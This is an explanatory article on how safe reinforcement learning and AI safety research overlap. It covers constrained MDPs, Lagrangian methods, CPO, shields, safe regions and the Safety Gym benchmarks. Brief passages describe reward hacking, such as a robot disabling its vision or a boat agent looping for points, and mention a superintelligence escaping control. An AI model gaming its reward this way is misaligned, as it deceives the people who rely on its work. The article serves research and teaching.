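# AI Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning: How Two Research Communities Overlap

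## What are the safe reinforcement learning and AI safety communities?

Safe reinforcement learning (safe RL) is a branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error while staying within stated safety limits. It comes from control theory and operations research, and researchers usually test it on robots and vehicles, often simulated ones. AI safety is a newer field that grew largely out of philosophical writing about machines more intelligent than people. Most people who identify with it want to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems, including systems that pursue unintended goals. The two fields came into close contact around 2016, when AI safety researchers turned to experiments with reinforcement learning agents.

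### Reinforcement learning, with and without limits

A robot vacuum cleaner learning to clean a flat is an example of an agent. At each moment it is in some state, which includes its position, battery charge and sensor readings. It takes an action, such as driving forward or turning, and ends up in a new state that depends partly on chance, since a wheel may slip on a rug. After each action it receives a number called the reward, such as one point for every patch of dirt removed. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and reinforcement learning (RL) improves the policy through experience so that the agent collects as much reward as possible.

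An untrained agent cannot know which actions will earn reward, so it has to try some whose results it cannot predict. Researchers call this exploration, and it causes much of the danger in reinforcement learning. For example, a robot that learns about stairs only by trial and error will fall while learning.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. A designer who worries about accidents could simply subtract points for them. But then the designer has to decide how many patches of dirt a broken vase is worth, and a robot with the wrong price will break vases whenever enough dirt lies behind them. The alternative is to record unsafe events in a separate number, the cost, and to put a ceiling on it. This gives a constrained Markov decision process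 (CMDP), which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the prevalent formalism of recent safe RL. With a single cost, the problem is:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, s and a are the state and action at step t, r is the reward, and c is the cost. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. E is the average over random outcomes, and d is the limit the designer sets on the cost. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit.

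A CMDP limits the average number of collisions, so a policy can satisfy it and still exceed the limit in a particular run. Suppose the dirtiest room in the flat is a crowded kitchen. If the robot cleans it, its total reward is 10 but it has four collisions. If it skips the kitchen, its reward is 6 and it has no collisions. With a limit of two collisions, and leaving discounting aside, the best policy enters the kitchen half the time. This gives an average reward of 8 and an average of two collisions, but the robot still has four collisions each time it cleans the kitchen.

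### From machine maintenance to safe exploration

The mathematics behind safe reinforcement learning is older than the field. Richard Bellman and others developed dynamic programming, a way of solving a long chain of decisions step by step, in the 1940s and 1950s, according to the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*. Operations researchers soon added limits to such problems. *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, from the 1960s, deals with a machine that wears out at random. The owner wants to replace it as seldom as possible while keeping the probability of a breakdown in service below a set bound. For equipment that ages, the best rule is simple and, like the robot's kitchen policy, partly random. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, dates the systematic study of MDPs with constraints to a chapter in Cyrus Derman's 1970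 textbook.

Safe RL researchers usually cite a later work, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which gave a unified treatment of a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others under fixed limits. His examples are delays, loss probabilities and throughput. His separate survey, *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, describes networks that guarantee each user a bound on delay and lost data for as long as a connection lasts. The "cost" in a CMDP was therefore originally something like a late data packet, but the mathematics applies equally well to a physical injury. However, the method can limit only the harms that somebody has specified as costs.

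Altman's setting usually assumes that the controller knows how its actions change the world, but a learning agent does not know this. Control theorists had their own tools for physical systems. One common approach is to define a region of safe states and keep the system inside it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues) contrasts the long history of safe control with the shorter history of safe RL algorithms.

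Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, argued that this was the wrong definition for a learning agent. Earlier exploration algorithms had strong guarantees only because they assumed that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can eventually undo every mistake. This assumption fails for a helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel called a policy safe if, whenever the experimenters recall the agent, it can return to its home state with at least a chosen probability. They gave an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one use the same action in the same state, so no list of forbidden states or actions could distinguish them.

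Deciding whether a safe policy exists in this sense is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel instead used a stricter condition that a computer can check. Their algorithm first finds the best way home from each state, then uses Altman's methods to solve a CMDP for the most informative exploration that keeps the way home open. In simulations, including one of a vehicle exploring Martian terrain, it explored better than conventional methods, which tended to get stuck.

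*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defined safe RL as learning policies that maximise expected return (the total discounted reward) in problems where reasonable performance, respect for safety constraints, or both matter during learning, deployment, or both. It sorted the methods into two families.

One family of methods changes the objective. Some of these methods maximise the worst outcome instead of the average. García and Fernández borrow an example in which one policy earns 311 points on average and another earns 310, apart from a small term common to both. In the worst case the first policy earns 44 and the second still earns 310, so a risk-averse agent should choose the second. Maximising the worst outcome makes a learner pessimistic, and in one test the pessimism was extreme. Other methods in this family subtract a penalty for risk,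 such as the variance of the return, or impose constraints as in a CMDP. García and Fernández also had doubts about constraints, because designers struggle to choose the threshold and such constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

The other family keeps the objective the same and changes how the agent explores. Designers can give the agent prior knowledge at the start, derive a policy from demonstrations, or provide a teacher that gives advice. Some methods instead use a measure of risk to guide the choice of actions. The winner of a 2009 helicopter-control competition seeded its search with copies of policies that flew without errors. García and Fernández argue for such outside help because an agent with no external knowledge has to visit a disastrous state, such as a helicopter crash, before it can label that state disastrous.

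### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The AI safety community started from a much larger worry. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine". The more direct predecessors are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2008 about AI as a risk to human existence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) distinguishes their positions. Bostrom reasoned that a superintelligent system could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, so research on its goals should come before the system is built. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and cause human extinction.

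The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, started in 2014 and soon published an open letter calling for research on robust and beneficial AI. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico as a landmark and lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which started in August 2016, among the new research groups. The community still lacked a set of problems that an ordinary machine learning researcher could work on.

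*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It illustrates five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It deliberately leaves out superintelligence, on the grounds that extreme scenarios can lead to speculation that lacks precision. Its six authors worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

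| Problem | What the robot might do | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster | The objective is wrong |
| Reward hacking | Cover up messes, or disable its own vision, so that it finds none | The objective is wrong |
| Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone, because it cannot ask people about every object | The objective is too expensive to check often |
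| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop | The objective is right, but learning itself does harm |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | The objective is right, but the training did not cover the situation |

Amodei and colleagues included safe exploration among their five problems, calling it "arguably the most studied" of them and referring readers to existing reviews. One approach they described, keeping the agent in states it can return from, is Moldovan and Abbeel's. In the same month, *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a safe RL paper, used that idea in an algorithm for a rover exploring an unknown map, with a motivation that did not depend on superintelligence.

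Amodei and colleagues asked whether existing safety methods would scale. A programmer can make a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, and this works when few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. They doubted that anyone could list every possible failure of an agent running a power grid. They also noted that many risk-sensitive methods had not yet been combined with deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most recent progress in AI. They found much less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking, the two problems that come from a wrong objective. The two communities thus shared a problem from the start, but it was one of five, and safe RL had mostly not studied side effects or reward hacking.

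### Why alignment researchers studied RL agents

Alignment is the task of making an AI system act as its designers or users intend, and early alignment researchers mostly pictured that system as an RL agent, partly for theoretical reasons. In the Future of Life Institute interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), Leike, who then led the agent alignment team at the AI company DeepMind, recalled coming to the subject around 2012 through AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI is an RL agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, predicts what would follow from each course of action, and takes the one with the most expected reward. Nobody could run it, but researchers could prove things about it.

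Deep RL then produced practical results that Leike cited as evidence it "was going somewhere": DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play Atari games, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Theory offered little help with such systems, but researchers could build them and watch them fail. RL is also unusually well suited to studying the central worry of alignment, because the goal is explicit in the reward function and anyone can see what happens when it is wrong. In Leike's example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled a lagoon endlessly, collecting points from targets that kept reappearing, and never finished the race.

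Leike and colleagues had already turned such failures into a set of tests, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), in which simple agents move around small grids. The tests cover safe exploration, side effects and reward gaming, among other problems. Both of the standard algorithms they tried learned to collect the visible reward quite well but failed where that reward left out part of what the designers wanted. The researchers expected this because neither algorithm had a way to detect what the reward left out.

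Alignment researchers shifted their attention from RL to language models as these improved, because they followed the systems that seemed most likely to become powerful. Many people had bet on RL after AlphaGo because the main alternative, learning from labelled examples, required expensive human labelling, while an RL agent could practise in cheap simulations. Language models also avoided the labelling problem, by learning to predict text, and they advanced faster than almost anyone had expected. OpenAI, which had initially focused heavily on RL, shifted much of its work to language models.

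Some members of the AI safety community later complained that the shift had come too late. They thought the community had put a very large share of its people and money into RL, and had steered newcomers towards RL environments on the ground that any learning problem can be recast as an RL problem, while the wider field was making most of its progress elsewhere. They wanted work spread across more approaches. A sceptic replied that this was not obviously right for such a small field, since a researcher working alone on a topic gets little done. The complaint looks fair for the late 2010s but less clearly so now, because developers went on to use RL to train the language models themselves. In 2019 Leike had also described anything a person can do "with a mouse and a keyboard" as a clearly scoped RL problem whose reward function was the unclear part, which is a good description of the computer-using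 agents that companies now build.

### Two loose labels

Both communities have loose boundaries. García and Fernández defined safe RL partly in retrospect, and they say that some of the methods they include were never designed with safety in mind. One of their examples of constrained RL is a New York State tax-collection system whose constraints were legal limits, business rules and staff resources.

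"AI safety" is an even looser term. Francis Rhys Ward, in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), noted that it also covers engineers who assemble evidence that a particular autonomous system meets its safety requirements, and who have little to do with superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) that the simplest definition, which counts any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field talk. Even the narrower community has several parts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an ethnographic study by Ahmed and colleagues, describes how effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), concern about existential risk and AI safety itself brought several communities together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)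 adds that the field has since widened to include technical governance and system safety, partly in response to critics who found it ideologically uniform and too focused on technology.

Some people belong to both communities on any reasonable definition, but the size of the overlap depends on the definitions used. Leike, for example, wrote a doctoral thesis on RL theory before leading alignment research on RL agents. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) addresses the first of the five problems that Amodei and colleagues set out, and it cites Altman's book, García and Fernández's survey and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

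## What do safe reinforcement learning methods guarantee?

Safe RL methods differ in what they guarantee and when the guarantee takes effect. Some are designed only to produce a policy that is safe once training has finished, so their guarantees don't cover accidents during training. Others cover every action from the start of training, but they require a model of the world beforehand.

For example, a delivery robot might choose between two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 10 but has a 0.2 chance of a collision, while the slow route earns 6 and never causes one. The robot's owner allows an average of at most 0.05 collisions per run. If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, it averages 0.2p collisions per run, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy within the limit takes the fast route 25% of the time and earns an average of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. This policy meets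 the limit exactly but still causes about 50 collisions over 1,000 runs.

### Lagrangian methods charge a price for cost

The owner can find this policy by hand because there are only two routes. For a larger task with known probabilities, a computer can find the best policy by linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Most tasks that interest RL researchers are too large for this method or have unknown probabilities.

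A Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary RL problem by charging the agent for each unit of cost. The charge is the Lagrange multiplier, λ, and the agent maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

where J_R and J_C are the average total reward and cost of policy π, and d is the limit. At a price of 20 per collision, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, the same as the slow one. At any lower price the fast route is better, and at any higher price the slow one is.

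The price of 20 is special for another reason. Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach at price λ. In the example, g is 10 at a price of 0, 8.5 at a price of 10, 7 at a price of 20 and 7.5 at a price of 30. Its lowest value, 7, is exactly the reward of the best policy within the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this match, called strong duality, holds for CMDPs under certain conditions. An algorithm can therefore solve the constrained problem by searching for the price with the lowest g. It trains the policy for a while, measures the average cost and then adjusts the price:

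$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The price rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The step size α sets how fast this happens.

Suppose the delivery robot makes 100 runs between price changes and always takes the better route at the current price. The price starts at 0 and α is 10. Each round on the fast route causes 0.2 collisions per run, which is 0.15 over the limit, so the price rises by 1.5. The robot takes the fast route for 14 rounds before the price passes 20, and has about 280 collisions when the limit allows 70. It then switches to the slow route, and the price falls by 0.5 a round until the fast route is better again. From then on, the robot spends one round in four on the fast route. Its long-run average equals the limit of 0.05 collisions per run, but in each round it has either 0.2 collisions per run or none.

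Neural network policies change more gradually than this, but they overshoot too. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle while staying inside a safe area. With the Lagrangian method, the robot roughly kept to the limit until it learned to run properly, at about the 350th update. Violations then increased faster than the penalty weight could adjust. In simpler tasks, they tried a very high starting weight of 1,000, which kept the agent within the limit but could greatly reduce the reward.

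The guarantee of a Lagrangian method applies only to the policy it converges to, not to the policies it tries during training. Even that guarantee assumes that training finds a good policy for each penalty weight and that the weight itself converges, and nobody can prove either for a large neural network. Researchers still use the method widely because it is simple and works with almost any RL algorithm, including the ones that train language models.

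Choosing a fixed penalty for accidents in advance is hard. In the ant task, a penalty of 1 produced policies with very high safety costs, and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward. The right penalty also varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalties from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest that left an agent with more than 75% of its unpenalised return. That penalty was 1 in a simple task called DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and 30 for a simpler robot with the same kind of goal.

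### Constrained Policy Optimization limits each update

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee that would hold throughout training. But an algorithm cannot measure the cost of a new policy without running it, which may be unsafe. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) instead predicts the cost from data already collected with the current policy. The prediction is reliable only for policies that behave much like the current one, so CPO also limits how much each update can change the policy.

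Each update solves this problem:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[A_R(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

Here π_k is the current policy. The advantage A_R measures how much more reward an action brings than the current policy's average choice in the same state, and A_C does the same for cost. The averages use states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take. The last condition keeps the new policy within a distance δ of the current one, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

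The new policy will visit somewhat different states from the old one, so the predicted cost can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error:

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The number ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring sign. A smaller step δ gives a tighter bound, but with realistic numbers the bound is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a δ of 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times ε. If the agent can incur at most one unit of cost per step, its total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε is above about 0.07. The proof limits the damage one update can do, but only experiments can show how well CPO keeps to a limit in practice.

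The algorithm used in practice also differs from the one in the proof. It replaces the constraint with a straight-line approximation and estimates everything from a sample of runs. It then shortens the step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If an earlier error has pushed the policy over the limit and no acceptable step exists, it makes an update that only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues added a safety margin by training a model to predict whether the agent would soon enter an unsafe state, and counting that risk as cost.

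CPO thus guarantees that the average cost will stay near the limit after every update, provided that training starts from a policy within the limit and each update is solved accurately. In the route example, a robot that starts by nearly always going slowly would take the fast route increasingly often, up to 25% of the time. It would avoid the Lagrangian robot's 280 early collisions, but it would still have the roughly 50 collisions per 1,000 runs that the limit permits.

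In the 2017 experiments, which used simulated robots ranging from a point mass to a humanoid, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while the Lagrangian method often left it too high or too low.

### Shields block an action before it does harm

Limiting an average is not enough for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm's maximum torque, where exceeding the limit once can cause irreversible damage. They note that researchers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learning algorithm. The best-known such mechanism is the shield.

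*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a hot-water tank whose controller has to learn to save energy. The tank holds 100 litres. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

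The designers first write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. For example, G(level < 100) means the level is always below 100 litres, and X refers to the next time step. A program translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as they break a rule. The designers also supply a second automaton, called the abstraction, which describes everything the tank could do in response to the valve, without assigning probabilities.

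The program then combines the two automata into a game. The environment determines how the water level changes, within the limits of the abstraction, and the controller chooses the valve setting. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. The water-tank game has 602 states, and a standard algorithm finds the ones from which the controller can win whatever the environment does. While the agent learns, the shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states. It can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

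This lets the shield block actions that could lead to a violation later. It prevents the valve from opening once the tank holds more than 93 litres, even though the tank still has plenty of room, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds. That could add 6 litres while nothing flows out.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the rules hold at every step during and after training, however well the agent has learned. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. In a test with a simulated car driving around a block, the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed and learned faster. However, an agent whose unsafe choices are always replaced may never learn to avoid them, so this type of shield has to stay on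 after training.

The proof holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs such an abstraction, but argue that this is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state of the environment.

In the route example, the shield forbids the fast route because it could lead to a collision. The robot takes the slow route every time, earning 6 per run instead of 7, and has no collisions in 1,000 runs. The shield would also forbid the fast route if the chance of a collision were one in a million, since the abstraction does not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. If the slow route also carried even a tiny risk, the robot would have no winning strategy, so the designers could not build this kind of shield.

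### Safe-region methods start small and expand

Safe-region methods need less knowledge at the start because the agent learns about its environment as it goes. They resemble Moldovan and Abbeel's rule that an exploring robot should always be able to return to where it started. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues applied the idea to continuous physical systems in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017).

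Some safe reinforcement learning methods aim to find the region of attraction, the set of states from which a policy always brings the system back to a chosen resting point without leaving the set. Control theorists find such regions with a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a value that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If every step under the policy lowers this value, the system ends up at the resting point, like a marble settling in a bowl. For a mechanical system, energy is often a good choice of Lyapunov function.

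The agent does not know exactly where each step leads, so it learns a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a margin of error. The margin shrinks as the agent collects data nearby. The algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It checks a grid of states to see whether the policy leads downhill even in the worst case within the margin of error. It requires a little extra descent, to cover the states between the grid points.
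2. It takes the largest bowl in which every grid point passes as the certified safe region.
3. Among the experiments that are sure to end inside this region, it tries the one whose result is most uncertain.
4. It updates the model and the policy with the new data, and the safe region can then grow.

Berkenkamp and colleagues proved that, with at least a chosen probability such as 95%, every region the algorithm certifies as safe lies inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the system out of it. The guarantee therefore covers learning as well as the final policy. Under further assumptions, the algorithm also explores at least as much as an idealised algorithm given an almost exact model of the system's behaviour within the safe region from the start.

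The assumptions are demanding. The system must respond smoothly, so that a small change in state or action never causes a sudden jump in behaviour. The model's margins of error must be correct. The designers also need a suitable Lyapunov function and a first policy that is safe in at least a small region.

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version of their method on balancing a simulated pendulum upright, using a motor too weak to bring it back past a certain angle. The initial model assumed too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the safe region had grown considerably and the pendulum had never fallen. Unlike the theoretical version, the practical version has no guarantee on exploration, and its margins of error hold with high probability for each state separately rather than for all states together.

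The method is also hard to scale. With 100 grid points per variable, a pendulum described by its angle and speed needs 10,000 checks, while a robot described by ten variables needs 10^20. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested using a finer grid only where needed.

The four families compare as follows:

| Method | What it guarantees | When | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian | Average cost within the limit | Once training converges | Training finds a good policy at each price, and the price settles |
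| CPO | Average cost no more than a bounded amount over the limit | After every update | The first policy is within the limit, and each update is solved accurately |
| Shielding | The agent never breaks the stated rule | At every step, during and after training | The abstraction covers everything the environment can do |
| Safe region | With high probability, the system can always recover | During and after learning | Smooth behaviour, correct margins of error, a safe first policy and a Lyapunov function |

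### Safety Gym reversed the ranking

By 2019 researchers had many such algorithms but no common way to compare them. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all at OpenAI, released a set of tests called Safety Gym in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Achiam had led the work on CPO, and Amodei was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots, the simple Point, the wheeled Car and the four-legged Doggo. Each can be given one of three tasks: reaching a goal, pressing the right button, or pushing a box. The robots have to avoid obstacles such as danger zones, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. With two levels of difficulty, this makes 18 constrained tasks. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. The experiments set a limit of 25 unsafe steps, on average, per episode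 of 1,000 steps.

Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times per task, with different random seeds. They compared the results with PPO, which, like TRPO, is a standard RL algorithm that ignores cost. A violation score of 0 means the agent kept within the cost limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Algorithm | Violation at the end | Return | Cost over all of training |
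|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 1.132 | 1.094 | 1.00 |
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.784 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.331 | 0.27 |

CPO earned far more reward than the Lagrangian methods, but its excess over the limit was 59% of PPO's. The benchmark ranks any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that respects it, so the Lagrangian methods ranked higher. This contradicted the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues attributed the difference to CPO's approximations, which seemed to fail on harder tasks. They had also left out the model that predicts unsafe states, which CPO had used as a safety margin, and they cautioned that they had tuned the algorithms by hand and might not have shown any of them at its best.

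The Lagrangian methods sacrificed a lot of performance for safety. On the Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had a low violation score of 0.021 but a return of 0.0, even though unconstrained PPO learned to control the same robot well. The safety limit was also generous by everyday standards. A Point or Car robot that stayed exactly at the limit throughout its 10 million training steps would have done something unsafe 250,000 times. Ray and colleagues thought that agents with a model or a memory of past experience might need fewer such accidents.

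### Results on Safety-Gymnasium

These scores are now out of date. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the benchmark at Peking University as *Safety-Gymnasium*, adding new robots, tasks with camera images or several agents, and tasks in which a robot should run fast without exceeding a speed limit. They also released a library of 16 safe RL algorithms.

The speed-limit tasks were much easier than navigation. On these, PPO-Lagrangian had 98% lower cost than PPO and 45% lower reward. Each safe algorithm kept its average cost over the six tasks within the limit, although some individual results exceeded it. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost, for example, was 2.38 times the limit with the humanoid robot.

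In Ji and colleagues' 20 navigation tasks, PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 14 and CPO in 8. In six of those 14, however, PPO-Lagrangian earned less than a tenth of PPO's reward, so it was safe partly because it achieved little. All eight safe algorithms broke the limit in one task, where a racing car had to press buttons. PPO-Lagrangian's cost also swung more widely around the limit than CPO's, much like the delivery robot's price but on a larger scale.

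Control engineering offers one way to reduce the swings. A PID controller, which can keep an oven at a set temperature, responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Ji and colleagues found that an algorithm using a PID controller to set the penalty spent less time far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID versions are special cases of this method. It reduced the swings in simulation, and its developers leave tests on real robots to future work.

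Other recent methods change the constraint the agent must satisfy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit on total cost with a requirement to survive each step. Across eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, its two algorithms had far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent and kept a competitive reward. But in the task where the Point robot must reach a goal, neither was within the benchmark's limit after a million training steps. *SteinGate* (2026) emphasizes rare runs with very high cost. On speed-limit tasks, it quickly reached policies within the cost limit, while CPO's cost fluctuated widely and often exceeded it.

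*RECREG* (2026) gives the clearest recent figures for the trade-off. It tests a new kind of shield on one of the original Safety Gym tasks, with five random seeds. All the agents below had to steer the Point robot past danger zones to a goal.

| Agent | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, unconstrained | 22.2 | 0.056 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 0.011 |
| AMBS, an earlier shield | 16.7 | 0.004 |
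| The new shield | 17.3 | 0.005 |

The Lagrangian agent kept 86% of the unconstrained return and removed about 80% of the violations. The new shield kept 78% and removed about 91%. These results are much better than the 2019 averages, but they come from a single fairly easy task, so they don't establish how far the whole field has come. Both shields let some violations through. The absolute guarantee of Alshiekh and colleagues requires an abstraction that is correct in advance, and in complex environments developers often have to use an approximation instead.

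Most of these comparisons come from researchers who developed the new methods, chose the tasks and tuned the competing methods. The comparisons consistently show that recent methods can remove most violations in simulation with a moderate loss of reward. None shows that an agent can learn a complex task from scratch without any violations.

### What all the methods take for granted

All four families assume that someone has correctly defined what is unsafe, which is easy to get wrong. In Safety Gym's easier goal tasks, for example, the scene contains a vase, but the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. An agent could break the vase in every episode and still have a perfect safety score. The designers did this on purpose, but forgetting the vase would have had the same result. For this reason, some alignment researchers object that constraints only shift the problem of stating what people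 want, moving it from the reward to the cost.

Agents might instead learn the constraints from people. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes agents that learned four Safety-Gymnasium tasks from 40 human demonstrations each, without seeing the cost function. The approach assumes, however, that the demonstrations include the situations in which safety matters.

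The methods also need an adequate description of the current state, and in some cases an adequate model of what will happen next. Alshiekh and colleagues tested a shield on the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agent received only the screen images, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level from the game's memory. A real submarine would have to rely on sensors, and if a faulty gauge showed plenty of oxygen, the shield would let the agent stay underwater. Berkenkamp and colleagues started with a model that had the wrong mass for their pendulum, but the pendulum never fell because the model's margin of error was wide enough to cover the mistake. Their guarantee fails if the model's error is larger than that margin.

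Finally, the guarantee holds only if the environment stays the same. If roadworks double the collision risk on the delivery robot's fast route to 0.4, the policy that exactly met the limit now causes 0.1 collisions per run on average. A Lagrangian method would raise the penalty for collisions in response, but only if the robot were still learning and someone were still counting collisions. Ray and colleagues suggested using Safety Gym to study agents that move to a task with new safety requirements, and Ji and colleagues warn that results from their simulator may not carry over to real applications.

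A shield can fail more abruptly. If the water tank leaks, its level may fall faster than the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues' construction counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. So once the shield detects such behaviour, it permits every action, including keeping the valve closed while the tank runs dry.

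## Do the two communities mean the same thing by "safe"?

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) describe the term "safe RL" as "heavily overloaded" and find four main uses of it. Researchers use it for an agent that performs consistently in varied conditions, one that keeps within constraints, one whose objective matches what people really want, or one that people can interrupt. Consistency and constraints are the traditional concerns of safe RL, while the right objective and human control are closer to the concerns of alignment researchers.

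### Five meanings within safe RL

Suppose a company's self-driving taxi earns an average of 100 a day. A faster policy would earn 130 on average, even after repairs, but would wreck the taxi on 4% of days, and on those days the company would lose money. The company could also leave the taxi parked and earn nothing. The two alternatives fare very differently under five common definitions of "safe":

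| A policy is safe if | Test for the taxi | Faster policy | Parked taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its cost stays below a limit | At most 0.05 wrecks a day on average | Safe | Safe |
| It never enters a forbidden state | No collisions, ever | Unsafe | Safe |
| Its worst-case return is good | No day ends in a loss | Unsafe | Safe |
| It does no worse than a baseline policy | At least 100 a day on average | Safe | Unsafe |
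| The agent can undo every step | The taxi can get home with a probability of at least 99% | Unsafe | Safe |

A cost limit can itself take several forms. Researchers may limit the average total cost, the probability of a high total, or the cost of every single step:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d,\qquad P\Big(\sum_t c_t>\eta\Big)\le\epsilon,\qquad c_t\le d\ \text{ for every } t$$

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez give the example of an electric car that must reach a charger before its battery runs out. If half of its trips need 50% of the battery and the other half need 130%, the average is 90%, so the car meets a 100% limit on average use but runs out of power on half its trips. A limit on the probability of exceeding 100% would rule this out.

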